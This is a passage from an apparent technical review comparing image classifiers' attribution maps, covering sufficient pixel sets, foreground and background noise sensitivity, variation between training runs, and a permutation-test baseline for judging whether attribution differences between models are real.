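The smaller receptive field reduced the count by about 40%, and batch normalization reduced it by almost 80% more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few channels with very large values dominate the prediction, so losing the patch behind one of them greatly weakens it. They found that the strongest channels in the last block of the ConvNeXt variants were indeed more dominant with batch normalization. The changes did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet.

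This is good evidence that a single design choice matters, because the researchers changed it within one architecture. But the training procedure matters as much. Distillation reduced the count for DeiT-S, which has no batch normalization, by 81%, from 2,408 to 468. Newer training procedures with more data augmentation (random changes to the training images) raised the number of sufficient sets for ResNet50 from 6.76 to between 9.5 and 11. Someone who compared ConvNeXt-T only with a ResNet50 trained the older way might have attributed that increase to ConvNeXt's design.

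Jiang and colleagues describe these behaviours but don't test them on shifted data, and they say they lack the evidence to judge whether compositionality is good or bad. They suggest it might help against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, because the prediction depends less on a few local features. Disjunctive networks might give steadier answers when an object is partly hidden. They also cite an earlier finding that DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy with half the image regions removed, while ResNet50 dropped to 0.1%. This fits the counts, but the two networks differ in too many ways for the result to be strong evidence about compositionality. Running the normalization variants of Swin-T on the same damaged images would be a better test.

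### Testing one network on another network's regions

Two networks can have the same number of sufficient sets in completely different parts of the picture. To compare the parts themselves, Jiang and colleagues used cross-testing. They computed an attribution map for model A with iGOS++, a method that uses integrated gradients to search for small regions that strongly affect the confidence. Then they took a blurred copy of the image, restored its pixels in the order of A's attributions, and recorded model B's confidence along the way. The average confidence over all steps is the insertion score $s$. They rescaled it for each network:

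$$\bar s = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

Here $t$ is the network's average confidence on the original images and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. If model B averages 0.9 on originals, 0.1 on blurred images and 0.7 during the restoration, its rescaled score is 0.75. A high score means the regions marked on A's map are also enough for B to regain most of its confidence.

One photograph of a bakery was reduced to only regions that mattered to Swin-T's prediction. Confidence that the image showed a bakery was then 0.83 for Swin-T and 0.89 for the distilled DeiT-S, but only 0.14 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.08 for VGG19.

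Over the dataset, networks of the same type generally scored well on each other's regions. In a plot of all the networks by similarity, older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXts, transformers and distilled transformers formed roughly separate groups. The ConvNeXt and Swin-T variants with batch normalization stayed with their own families, so batch normalization changed how these networks respond to missing patches but apparently had little effect on which patches they use. Training also affected the grouping, since distillation moved transformers closer to the convolutional networks, and the older and newer convolutional groups both contain ResNet50s.

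Regions chosen for the older convolutional networks worked for all the other networks, but the older networks scored noticeably worse on regions chosen for ConvNeXts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those used by the newer ones. But the older networks were also trained with less data augmentation, so they may instead score worse because they perform poorly on partly blurred images. Rescaling the scores corrects for differences on fully blurred and fully sharp images, but not on partly blurred ones.

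Jiang and colleagues also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet50, which have individual accuracies of 82.1%, 81.2% and 80.0%. The averaged predictions reached 82.9%, which they take as a sign that the families use partly different features. However, averaging three networks of one type often raises accuracy too, and they do not report that comparison. The test used ordinary ImageNet images, so it does not show whether these differences affect performance under domain shift.

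### Minimal sets of pixels

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) object to how Jiang and colleagues define a sufficient set. Under that definition, if a network gives its top class a confidence of 0.30 on the full image, patches that give the same class 0.27 are sufficient even if another class now scores higher. Kelly and colleagues require the original class to still rank first, and they use single pixels instead of grid patches. But they set no minimum confidence, so a set can qualify with a very weak prediction.

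Their program, ReX, perturbs images instead of using gradients. It divides a picture into four parts, covers every combination of parts with a constant value, and runs the network on each result. Parts that are often visible when the network still returns the original class receive more "responsibility", and the program divides them further and tests the pieces. It repeats this process from 20 different random divisions and ranks all pixels by responsibility. It then adds pixels to an otherwise covered image in that order until the network returns the original class. The added pixels form an approximately minimal set sufficient for that class.

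Kelly and colleagues applied ReX to 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, on 1,000 ImageNet images. The architectures include EVA, a vision transformer (ViT) with a pretraining method designed for very large models, and Inception, an older convolutional design. The ranges below cover the 500 images with known labels.

| Architecture | Average share of the image in the set | Accuracy |
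|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The differences between architectures are statistically significant, as are the differences within every architecture except Inception. One ViT needed a larger share of the image than any ResNet, but the other two needed less.

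These results partly contradict the patch study, in which the transformers trained without distillation needed 15% to 18% of the patches and the ordinary convolutional networks needed 12% to 15%. In this study, most transformers needed less of the image than the convolutional networks other than ConvNeXt. The two studies covered the hidden parts differently, defined sufficiency differently and used different networks. Any of these differences could have reversed the order, so it is not safe to conclude that transformers generally need more of the image.

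Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting in large models, which they call "myopic". This seems doubtful without a test on new kinds of images, which they don't report. The networks with small sets were also among the most accurate. A small set may also show that the network tolerates strange images well, as Kelly and colleagues mention, because the network has to recognise an object in an almost entirely blank image. The study doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training, because the networks also differ in pretraining data and size.

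The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate network of each architecture and measured overlap by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas and equals 1 for identical sets. It ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT. Unequal sizes explain some of the low overlap. EVA's sets covered about 5% of the image and Inception's about 22%, so even a typical EVA set entirely inside an Inception set would score only 0.38.

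Two networks with low overlap may still be able to use each other's pixels. Jiang and colleagues found about 7 to 13 sufficient sets per image, while Kelly and colleagues kept only the one ReX ranked highest. The head and the tail of a fox could each be sufficient for both networks, but with the head ranked first for one and the tail for the other, their Dice coefficient would be zero. Testing each network on the other's region would reveal the agreement, and in the patch study the newer networks scored around 0.8 on each other's regions.

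Kelly and colleagues also found that, in all 15 networks, the average set was larger for wrong predictions than for right ones. After adjusting for differences between the networks, they estimated the increase at 2.6% of the image's area, with a standard error of 0.4%. For the largest EVA model, the average was 5.2% for right predictions and 6.5% for wrong ones. They call the effect small. They propose using set size to flag doubtful predictions, but do not report how many mistakes this would catch.

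### Noise on the object and noise on the background

A sufficient set may lie on the object or on the background, and we can't tell which from its size. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built a dataset called RIVAL10 to separate objects from backgrounds. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects and of 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and floppy ears.

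Moayeri and colleagues added random noise either to the object or to the background and measured how much accuracy fell. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the mean of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that mean accuracy. Suppose model A scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background. The gap is 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, so its RFS is 0.33. Model B scores 85% and 95%, a gap of 0.10 out of a possible 0.20, so its RFS is 0.5. A negative value means noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

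The researchers kept each network's pretrained layers fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images. Several comparisons in the table isolate a cause better than others. Adversarial training also trains the network on images altered to fool it. SimCLR and CLIP use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching inputs similar embeddings. SimCLR matches two altered versions of one picture, and CLIP matches pictures with captions.

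| Comparison | Shared | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained and standard ResNets | architecture, training images | adversarial training | RFS much lower with adversarial training |
| SimCLR and standard ResNet50 | architecture, training images | training objective, augmentation | RFS lower with SimCLR |
| CLIP and standard networks | type of architecture | training objective, training images | RFS generally lower with CLIP |
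| DeiT and ViT | type of architecture | training images, augmentation | RFS much lower for DeiT |
| ViTs with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches | training images | patch size | RFS lower with larger patches |

The comparison between ResNets and transformers is less controlled, because DeiTs were trained with much heavier augmentation than standard ResNets, though on the same ImageNet images. As the noise increased, the RFS of transformers rose while that of ResNets stayed about the same. Transformers also did well on images with grey backgrounds, where SimCLR and the adversarially trained ResNets lost the most accuracy. The architecture may be responsible for these patterns, but the experiment is not enough to establish that.

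Moayeri and colleagues then checked whether attribution maps show the same differences. They used Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by the gradients of the class score and sums them into a coarse heatmap. They marked every pixel valued at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then measured alignment by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the marked region and the object divided by the area covered by either. If the marked region and the object each cover 30% of the image and share 20%, together they cover 40%, so the alignment is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5.

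Average alignment was similar across the models despite the large differences in RFS. The supplement to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* adds four other measures of alignment, which do not rank the models consistently. Adversarially trained ResNets had high alignment even though they had the lowest RFS. Someone choosing between a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet by their pooled Grad-CAM maps would not have learned that the second was more sensitive to backgrounds.

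The maps were more useful for finding individual problems. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by how little of the attribution fell on the object, and found networks that relied on water and coasts to recognize ships and on branches and bird feeders to recognize birds. Differences between classes were also much larger than differences between models. In the noise test on ship images, many networks were often more sensitive to the background than to the ship.

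### Adversarial training on shifted data

The result for adversarially trained ResNets has the best evidence from shifted data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 such networks with standard ones of the same architecture. Ten were trained against attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image (the $\ell_2$ norm), and ten against attacks that limit the change to any one pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

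They used several test sets that break the usual link between objects and backgrounds. On ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks lost more accuracy than the standard network, compared with five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. The relative loss was 18.9% for the ResNet50 with the strongest $\ell_2$ training and 9.7% for the standard ResNet50. On Waterbirds, which puts some land birds over water and some water birds over land, all the $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the standard ones.

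Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, which could explain lower accuracy on shifted images. To account for this, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to the whole picture. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual settings, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Greater reliance on backgrounds would produce this result, though ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation.

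They offer an explanation based on a simple linear model. An attacker with a limited $\ell_2$ budget has to divide it among the features the model uses. If the model also uses background features, the attacker has to spread the budget more thinly, so adversarial training favors using them. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change extra features without changing the others less, and the effect appears only if the background features are large compared with the others. This fits the weaker results for the $\ell_\infty$ networks.

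The researchers kept the architecture and training images the same. The difference came from adding noise to regions, although they had linked it to shifted data. Grad-CAM alignment had missed the difference.

### Attributions under supervised contrastive learning

Unlike SimCLR, supervised contrastive learning uses class labels in pretraining, and trains a network to give images of the same class similar embeddings. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares it with cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, and with triplet loss, an older contrastive method that uses one matching and one non-matching image at a time. The comparison uses ResNets trained on two datasets, with five runs for each objective. The table shows the Grad-CAM results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, which has 50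 classes and outlines of the objects.

| | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.17% | 85.85% | 82.55% |
| Pixel-flipping score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Similarity of maps before and after slight noise (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of maps for two different classes (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Share of attribution inside the object | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
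| Highest attribution inside the object | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Pixel flipping tests faithfulness by removing pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest and recording how quickly the model's confidence falls. The supervised contrastive networks had the best scores on both datasets. Their maps also changed less under slight noise, but they were worse at telling classes apart on ImageNet-S50.

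A good pixel-flipping score can come from the model instead of the map. If removing any tenth of the pixels halves model B's confidence but barely affects model A's, B scores better whatever the map looks like. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the maps of cross-entropy networks may not be less faithful. They suggest that contrastive networks may give more reliable predictions on images with missing pixels, which would make the test more reliable. Removing pixels in random order and measuring how much each model's confidence drops would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the map.

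Arrighi and colleagues call the last two rows of the table too noisy to interpret because the figure of 0.84 has a standard deviation of 0.37. But a yes-or-no measure over single images has the same standard deviation when 84% of the answers are "yes", so the 0.37 is probably not the variation between training runs. With 1,000 test images, the average would have a standard error of about 0.01. The two leading methods would still be hard to tell apart, but the lower score under triplet loss is probably real.

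All three objectives were tested with the same architecture and datasets, but the training procedure differed. On ImageNet-S50, the supervised contrastive networks used stronger augmentation and a different optimizer than the cross-entropy networks, and on CIFAR10 they trained for 500 epochs instead of 200. We therefore can't attribute the differences to the objective alone. Arrighi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that contrastive training helps networks detect unfamiliar images, but they did not test their own networks on shifted data. They could apply the noise test from RIVAL10 to these networks, because ImageNet-S50 has the outlines the test requires.

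The study also points to a problem with any comparison across training methods. If Grad-CAM maps are more faithful for model B than for model A, the difference between the models' mean attributions reflects both the quality of the maps and the evidence the models use.

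## How much do attributions differ between models that should be equivalent?

Neural network training starts from random weights, shuffles the training images and often switches off random units, which is called dropout. Two runs of the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, training images and settings, therefore produce networks with different attributions, although their accuracy is usually almost the same. If two runs of one recipe differ by 0.10 on a cluster of petals, then a difference of 0.10 between model A and model B is no evidence that the difference comes from their recipes.

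Most of the comparisons described so far lack this baseline, including the watermark experiments of Schoop and colleagues and of Hinns and Martens.

### Telling two runs apart by their explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks after changing the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. They used MNIST and MIMIC-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays in which the networks had to detect edema (a build-up of fluid). They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients and with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

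To compare two runs, they computed both runs' attribution maps for the test images and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell which run a map came from. If it is right with accuracy $M_{(a,b)}$ for runs $a$ and $b$, the separability of the two runs and the consistency of the recipe are

$$S_{(a,b)} = 2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\bigr| \qquad C = 1 - \text{average of } S_{(a,b)} \text{ over all pairs}$$

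An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing and gives a consistency of 1. For four convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds, the accuracies for the six pairs were between 0.973 and 0.979. An accuracy of 0.975 gives a separability of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.05.

| Model | Images | Accuracy on the task | Consistency (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | 94.1% | 0.94 |
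| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| Convolutional network, two layers | MNIST | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |

Watson and colleagues summarise this as a consistency of about 33% on average for networks and 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. The two figures come from different datasets. The 33% is for DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays with SHAP, and the same architecture scored only 17% with Integrated Gradients. The 94% is for MNIST, where the networks scored between 0 and 22%, so the gap on the same dataset is even larger.

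Another reason the support vector machine is a weak comparison is that its training has a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the data should barely affect the trained model. The 94% mainly confirms that the measure is high when two models are nearly the same.

Consistency can be low even when the attributions differ only slightly at each pixel, because a classifier can combine many tiny differences. Suppose the attributions of 784 pixels vary independently from image to image, and each pixel's attribution is on average 0.1 standard deviations higher in run $b$ than in run $a$. This difference would not be noticeable on a heatmap. But the best linear classifier combines the pixels into a difference of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ standard deviations and identifies the run correctly about 92% of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.16. Real pixels are correlated, which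 weakens the effect, but maps that look alike can still have a consistency near zero.

The measure can also miss large differences. Suppose run $a$ relies on the head of the horse in half of the photographs and on the legs in the rest, and run $b$ does the reverse. Their attributions differ on every photograph, yet both runs produce the same mixture of head maps and leg maps. The logistic regression receives only the maps, so it can't distinguish the runs, and the consistency is 1.

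Watson and colleagues describe $M$ as the "average training accuracy from 10-fold cross validation", which may mean that they tested the logistic regression on the maps it was trained on, inflating the accuracy. I would not expect this to matter much on MNIST, where there are two maps for each of 10,000 test images. Even if the two sets of maps had no real difference, a linear classifier with 784 inputs would reach roughly 58% on the maps it was trained on, far below 97.5%. X-ray maps usually have many more pixels than there are test images, so a linear classifier could reach 100% on them with no real difference between the sets. The actual figure was about 83%, so either they used held-out maps or something else limited the overfitting.

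### From single maps to averages over a dataset

Comparing maps directly gives a better idea of how large the differences are. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 200 networks with different random seeds and 200 with one training image removed, for each image dataset. They compared the networks' input gradients by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. For reference, they also compared one network's maps of different images.

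| Dataset and source of variation | Same image, two networks | Two images, same network |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), new seed | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one training image removed | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Microscope images of bowel tissue, new seed | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Bowel tissue, one training image removed | 0.81 | 0.18 |

On Fashion-MNIST, changing the seed altered the map more than changing the picture did, perhaps partly because every garment sits in the middle of the frame, which makes the maps of different pictures alike. On the tissue images, the maps hardly depended on the seed. The tissue networks started from the same ImageNet weights, while the clothing networks appear to have started from scratch, and a shared starting point probably keeps runs close together. This may also explain why DenseNet-121, which Watson and colleagues fine-tuned from pretrained weights, was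 more consistent than their MNIST networks.

Using the same seed for A and B does not solve the problem. Removing just one of the 60,000 clothing images lowered the similarity to 0.62, and two recipes usually differ by much more than one image.

Black and colleagues also prove that a model's labels barely constrain its gradients. Given a two-class model and almost any unrelated function, they construct a second model that assigns every input the same label as the first but has the unrelated function's gradients everywhere except close to the decision boundary. They do this by adding a constant to the unrelated function where the label is positive and subtracting one where it is negative, which produces the right labels without changing the gradients.

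The noise level also varies with the architecture. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares networks trained on five splits of a set of retinal photographs. The median correlation between two networks' maps was generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. A baseline measured on one architecture therefore can't be used for another.

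A dataset-level comparison averages over many images, which removes some of this noise but not all of it. If $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ is the spread of a cluster's attributions from image to image and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the spread of its true average from run to run, the average measured on $n$ independent images has the variance

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n}$$

Using more images shrinks only the second term. If one run happens to rely more on petals than another does, it does so across the dataset, and the difference will remain in an average over a million photographs.

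The evidence on the size of the first term is mixed. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank the regions of each image by attribution, take each region's median rank over the test set, and correlate the resulting profiles between models. They report that these correlations were stable across seeds on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. But *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports substantial variation in another pooled statistic, the overlap between the peaks of saliency maps and the regions that experts had marked on chest X-rays. The five runs of each model differed only in their initial weights. A correlation over all regions may well be stable even when the value for one region varies, and a mean attribution difference uses the value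 for one cluster.

Re Depaolini and Hasson come closest to measuring differences both between training runs and between architectures in one image study. They trained ten variants of each architecture to predict authenticity ratings, using different seeds and different splits of the data. Maps from variants of the same architecture typically agreed well, while maps from different architectures agreed only weakly. Noise between runs is unlikely to explain the weak agreement, because they averaged each architecture's ten maps before comparing architectures, which removes much of that noise. However, they froze the pretrained layers and retrained only a small final part. Full retraining would probably have made the variants of each architecture differ more.

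### Subtracting one model's attributions from the other's

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, propose a check for model updates based on the delta attribution, which is model B's attribution minus model A's for each feature of each input:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x) = \phi_{B,i}(x) - \phi_{A,i}(x)$$

Their preprint covers five classical kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, on two tables of measurements and on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. Each feature's attribution is the drop in the class score when the feature is set to its average over the training data. The attributions for both models are for the class that B predicts, so the comparison doesn't mix classes.

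To check whether the deltas account for the change in the model's output, Hemmat and Fatemi compute a conservation error. With $\Delta f(x) = f_B(x) - f_A(x)$, it is the average over all inputs of

$$\Bigl|\sum_i \Delta\phi_i(x) - \Delta f(x)\Bigr|$$

They do not expect it to be zero, since removing features one at a time ignores their interactions, and they suggest switching to a method such as Integrated Gradients when it is high. This would help, but the error still need not be zero. By completeness, each model's attributions add up to its score on the input minus its score on the reference $x'$, and subtracting A's sum from B's gives

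$$\sum_i \Delta\phi_i(x) = \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x')$$

Suppose model A scores a photograph at 2 and a black reference image at 0.5, while model B scores them at 3 and 1. The Integrated Gradients attributions add up to 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so the deltas add up to 0.5, although B scores the photograph 1 higher than A does. The missing 0.5 is the conservation error, which with Integrated Gradients equals the difference between the two models' scores on the reference image.

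Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of models. In five, the conservation error was exactly zero and the ten most important features were the same. They treat these as controls with small, cosmetic changes, but in all five the two models appear to be the same function:

- Three pairs of nearest-neighbour models differ only in how the program searches for the neighbours. Both searches are exact and find the same ones.
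- One pair of support vector machines differs in whether a width parameter, gamma, has the setting "scale" or "auto". "Scale" divides 1 by the number of features times the variance of the data, and "auto" divides 1 by the number of features. On standardised data the variance is 1, so both give the same value.
- One pair of random forests on the Wine data, which has 13 features, considers either $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ or $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ features at each split. Rounded down, both are 3, and both forests used the same seed.

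These controls test the code by subtracting a function's attributions from themselves, which gives zero if the code works. They contain no retraining noise because every run used seed 42.

The same gamma change on the Wine data should also have no effect. Hemmat and Fatemi still list it among the large structural changes, because the size of its deltas correlated at 0.96 with the size of the change in output. A correlation ignores scale, so rounding differences alone could produce such a value.

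One of their comparisons comes close to a retraining control. Adding trees to a random forest mainly reduces its random variation, so a forest of 300 trees should rely on about the same features as one of 100. The table shows the total size of the deltas for this change and for one that restricts the forest by limiting its trees to a depth of 5.

| Change to the random forest | Breast Cancer | Digits | Wine |
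|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 300 trees | 38.79 | 43.01 | 29.76 |
| From unlimited depth to depth 5 | 78.55 | 60.15 | 10.93 |

Adding trees changed the attributions half as much as limiting tree depth did on one dataset, and nearly three times as much on another. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest numerical thresholds for calling an update benign or risky, but without knowing how much attributions differ between two ordinary training runs, we can't tell which label retraining alone would receive.

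The units add to the difficulty. Forests and nearest-neighbour models return probabilities, which the program converts to log-odds, apparently with a constant of $10^{-9}$ to avoid dividing by zero. A unanimous vote of five neighbours then scores about 20.7 and a vote of four to one scores 1.4, so one neighbour changing its vote can cause a huge delta. This may be why these two kinds of model had the largest average deltas in the study.

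### Trees, linear models and networks

*Delta-Audit* mostly compares models of the same kind. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) tests whether models of different kinds have the same attributions when they make the same predictions. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a kind of model can represent. The study uses 24 datasets, nearly all of them tables with a yes-or-no outcome, and compares SHAP attributions only on cases where all five models predicted the same label.

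The models were four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression. The rank correlation between two models' attributions averaged 0.68 when both were tree ensembles and 0.42 when one was the logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, prior convictions were the main factor in one model and age was the main factor in the other for defendants whom both models labelled high-risk.

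Some of this gap is expected because trees can model interactions between features. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, regardless of the other features. A tree can learn that experience matters more for people with a degree, and the Shapley value of experience then depends on education. Thackshanaramana B argues that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains such interactions.

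To rule out training noise, the study also compares two runs of XGBoost, a tree method, with different seeds. Their correlation was exactly 1.000 with no spread, compared with 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost probably makes no random choices with its default settings, so this is another comparison of a model with itself.

A smaller comparison that includes neural networks is more relevant to image classifiers:

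| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Neural network and linear model | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Attributions from two networks agreed barely more than those from a network and a tree. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to random initialisation and training order, and calls it a limitation of the account. It is the main result for anyone comparing two image networks, because the noise between runs of a network is almost as large as the difference between kinds of model. The only test on images, a preliminary one on MNIST, lacked the control for training noise, and 32.2% of pairs in it fell below 0.5.

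### A baseline from repeated runs

The remedy is to train each recipe several times and treat the run, rather than the image, as the unit of evidence:

1. Train several runs of recipe A and of recipe B, each with its own seed and data order.
2. Build one pool of segments and sort it into clusters once. Score the pool under every run, so that no difference comes from separate samples.
3. For each run, compute the average attribution of each cluster.
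4. For each cluster, subtract the average over A's runs from the average over B's, and look at how much runs of the same recipe differ.
5. Shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the runs in every possible way, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. This share is the p-value.
6. Correct for the number of clusters.

The following numbers are invented. Five runs of each recipe score three clusters from the flower photographs.

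| Cluster | Five runs of A | Five runs of B |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.42, 0.25, 0.39, 0.34 |
| Petals | 0.50, 0.38, 0.46, 0.34, 0.42 | 0.36, 0.47, 0.30, 0.39, 0.38 |
| Leaves | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.13, 0.11, 0.15, 0.12, 0.14 |

Someone who compared only the first run of A with the third run of B would find that B gives petals 0.20 less attribution. If they compared the fourth run of A with the second run of B instead, they would find that B gives petals 0.13 more. The next table compares all the runs, and its third column gives the average gap between two runs of the same recipe.

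| Cluster | Mean attribution difference | Gap within a recipe | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Petals | −0.04 | 0.08 | 90/252 = 0.36 | 1 |
| Leaves | 0.03 | 0.02 | 10/252 = 0.040 | 0.12 |

There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. For the watermark, only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference as large as 0.30. The difference for petals is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same recipe. The difference for leaves would be significant at the usual 0.05 level if leaves were the only cluster, but testing three clusters gives three chances of a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of clusters, and the difference for leaves is then no longer significant.

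The number of runs limits how small the p-value can get. With one run of each recipe, it is always 1, because swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the difference. The minimum is 0.10 with three runs each, 0.029 with four, and 0.008 with five. A Bonferroni correction for 50 clusters requires at least seven runs of each. A less conservative correction divides each cluster's difference by its spread over all the runs, records the largest result across clusters for each shuffle, and compares the real differences, scaled the same way, with these maxima. The smallest possible p-value then no longer depends on the number of clusters.

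Shuffling images or segments instead of runs would be a mistake when comparing recipes. Two runs of the same recipe produce different networks, and with thousands of segments, almost any two would differ significantly. Shuffling images or segments is appropriate only for a question about two particular networks. For example, a hospital replacing one network with another may reasonably care that the new one relies on a ruler in the picture, even if the next training run would not. The hospital needs repeated runs to find out whether the new recipe causes this.

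Averaging over runs also makes the attributions steadier. Black and colleagues found the maps of ensembles agreed with each other more than those of single networks, and that this agreement rose with the number of networks in the ensemble.

If training ten networks takes too much compute, or B comes from another company that won't retrain it, the user can train only recipe A repeatedly and check whether B lies further from the other networks than any run of A does. With $k$ runs of A, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$, so testing one cluster at the 0.05 level requires at least 19 runs, and testing three with a Bonferroni correction requires 59. That many runs are rarely practical for large networks, but even three or four give a rough idea of which differences are too small to take seriously.

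## Does a difference in attribution mean that the models use different evidence?

A difference in attribution may not come from a difference in the evidence the models use, even if it exceeds the noise between training runs. Two models can return the same labels, or even the same probabilities, for every image and still have different attributions.

### Same answers, different attributions

In the earlier example, model B's logits are exactly twice model A's. B uses the same evidence in the same proportions and returns the same labels, but its attributions are twice as large because the gradient of $2S_c$ is twice the gradient of $S_c$. B is also more confident. When A's logits are 2 and 0, A gives the top class a probability of 0.88, while B's logits are 4 and 0 and it gives that class 0.98.

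The usual repair is to normalise each map by dividing it by the sum of its absolute values, which cancels the factor of two:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The invented numbers below show what the division discards.

| | Watermark | Petals | Watermark, normalised | Petals, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A with doubled logits | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
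| A with more weight on the watermark | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| A nearly untrained network | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the third row, the petals appear to lose importance although their attribution has not changed. In the fourth, a network that hardly responds to anything looks just like model A. A milder correction is to divide all of a model's maps by one number, such as the model's average total absolute attribution per image. This also cancels the doubling, and preserves the differences between images with strong and weak evidence.

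A second case is harder to notice, because even the probabilities agree. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

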